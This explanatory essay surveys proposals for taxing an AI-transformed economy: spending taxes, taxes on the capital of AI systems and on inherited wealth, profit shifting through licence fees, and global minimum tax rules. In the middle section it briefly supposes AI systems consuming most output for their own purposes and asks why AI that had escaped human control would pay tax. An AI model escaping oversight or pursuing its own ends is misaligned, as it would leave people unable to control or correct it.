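Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing what people spend. Under a permanent 25 percent tax on spending, £100 buys £80 of goods, whether the buyer earned the money last week or inherited it. The tax therefore takes a fifth of the value of both existing fortunes and pay. It doesn't discourage saving, because the rate will be the same next year. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a single 37.5 percent tax on spending. Everyone would receive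 an equal payment from the revenue, so people who spend little would get back more than they paid.

Charges on AI use could work the same way, provided they fall only on final customers. Taxing every token that companies buy would discourage them from using AI where it is most useful. Korinek and Lockwood also favour public shareholdings acquired early, since these would pay more as wage taxes raised less.

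Carvalho doubts that a spending tax would raise enough if most people had lost their jobs and had little to spend. The rich might also buy less. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax at several points between making cars and hiring a gardener. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and looked after its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

In a more distant stage, AI systems might use most of the economy's output for their own purposes, leaving human spending a small share. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing forest, where taking more makes people better off now but leaves less to harvest later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

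Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would pay tax at all. If people were still in charge, he would worry less about taxing capital, which most countries already do. He thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this may be worth some lost investment. He also doubts that a basic income would be enough for people who had lost their careers, and suggests subsidising work that people find meaningful but the market doesn't pay for.

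### Inherited capital

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI will make inherited wealth far more important. In the past, when rich families saved more, their extra machines needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so the return on capital fell and wages rose, which limited how much faster income from capital could grow than wages. If robots can use the hammers, that limit disappears, and extra capital keeps earning well without raising anyone's pay.

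Rich families also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that small savers can't buy. Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another. If the richer family's wealth grows by 6 percent a year and the other's by 3 percent, the richer family will have 42 times as much after fifty years. New entrepreneurs have usually broken into the ranks of the richest, but AI systems that start companies would be property that owners could pass to their heirs. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital, or on income from it, could then prevent extreme inequality.

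Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share could fall a long way without reaching zero. It reaches zero only if people have no comparative advantage over machines in anything, or if capital accumulates forever. Endless accumulation is unlikely if AI equipment quickly becomes obsolete. An investor who wants a 4 percent annual return on a chip that loses 30 percent of its value each year needs it to earn about 34 percent of its value a year, so investment may stop long before there is enough capital to push labour's share to zero.

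Albrecht also thinks taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still have jobs. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 20 percent tax means an investment must earn 5 percent before tax. Projects that would have earned between 4 and 5 percent don't go ahead, so workers have less equipment and earn lower wages.

This objection applies to taxes on the ordinary return, which Korinek and Lockwood also advise against where spending taxes work. It is much weaker against taxes on rent, since an owner who needs a 4 percent return and earns 30 percent will invest anyway. They suggest a tax that lets companies deduct all their investment at once, so that only the excess return is taxed, but the government would also have to share the losses. Norway has had a roughly similar tax on oil since 2022, and pays companies part of their losses. This approach would suit AI developers such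 as OpenAI, which are still spending far more than they earn.

### Land stayed, but profits can move

In 1821, Ricardo argued against discouraging the use of machinery because he thought owners would take their capital abroad, which would be even worse for workers. British landowners could not move their land abroad, and Norway's oilfields are equally fixed. Under the income tax that Peel revived in 1842, tenants paid the tax on their landlord's rental income and deducted it from the rent, so a landlord who moved to Paris still paid.

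A developer can put the legal rights to an AI model in a low-tax country and charge its own subsidiaries for using it. Suppose a British subsidiary earns £100 of profit and pays £90 of it as a licence fee to a sister company in a tax haven. British corporation tax at 25 percent then raises £2.50 instead of £25. Data centres are harder to move, but their chips last only a few years, and the company can install the replacements elsewhere.

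The United States is best placed to tax AI rents, because most of the leading companies are American and it taxes its citizens wherever they live. Carvalho expects the strain to be worse in other countries, which could lose taxes on their workers' wages while the profits from replacing those workers go to American companies.

International rules have closed part of the gap. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. If the haven in the example charged 5 percent, the agreement would add a £9 top-up to the £4.50 the haven collected. The two countries would then receive £16, still less than £25, and Britain would receive no more than before if the haven collected the top-up itself. In January 2026 the countries exempted groups based in the United States from the rules that let other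 governments collect the top-up when the country where the profits are made does not. Those groups must still pay any top-up that a country charges on profits made there.

A companion plan would have moved some taxing rights to the countries where customers live. Those countries could have taxed a quarter of the profit that the largest and most profitable companies earn above 10 percent of revenue. If NVIDIA kept earning at the rate of its latest quarter, the plan would make about $66 billion of its yearly profit taxable in its customers' countries. Governments published a draft treaty in 2023, but it has not come into force. United Nations members are negotiating a separate tax convention, which they hope to finish in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in 2025.

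Countries acting alone can still tax sales. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2 percent on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company can move its patents and head office abroad, but it can't avoid such a tax without giving up those customers. The American government has threatened tariffs in response to such taxes, and Canada dropped its own in 2025 to keep trade talks going. A spending tax like Korinek and Lockwood's would be harder to attack as discriminatory because it would apply to domestic and foreign AI alike, though customers would probably pay much of it.
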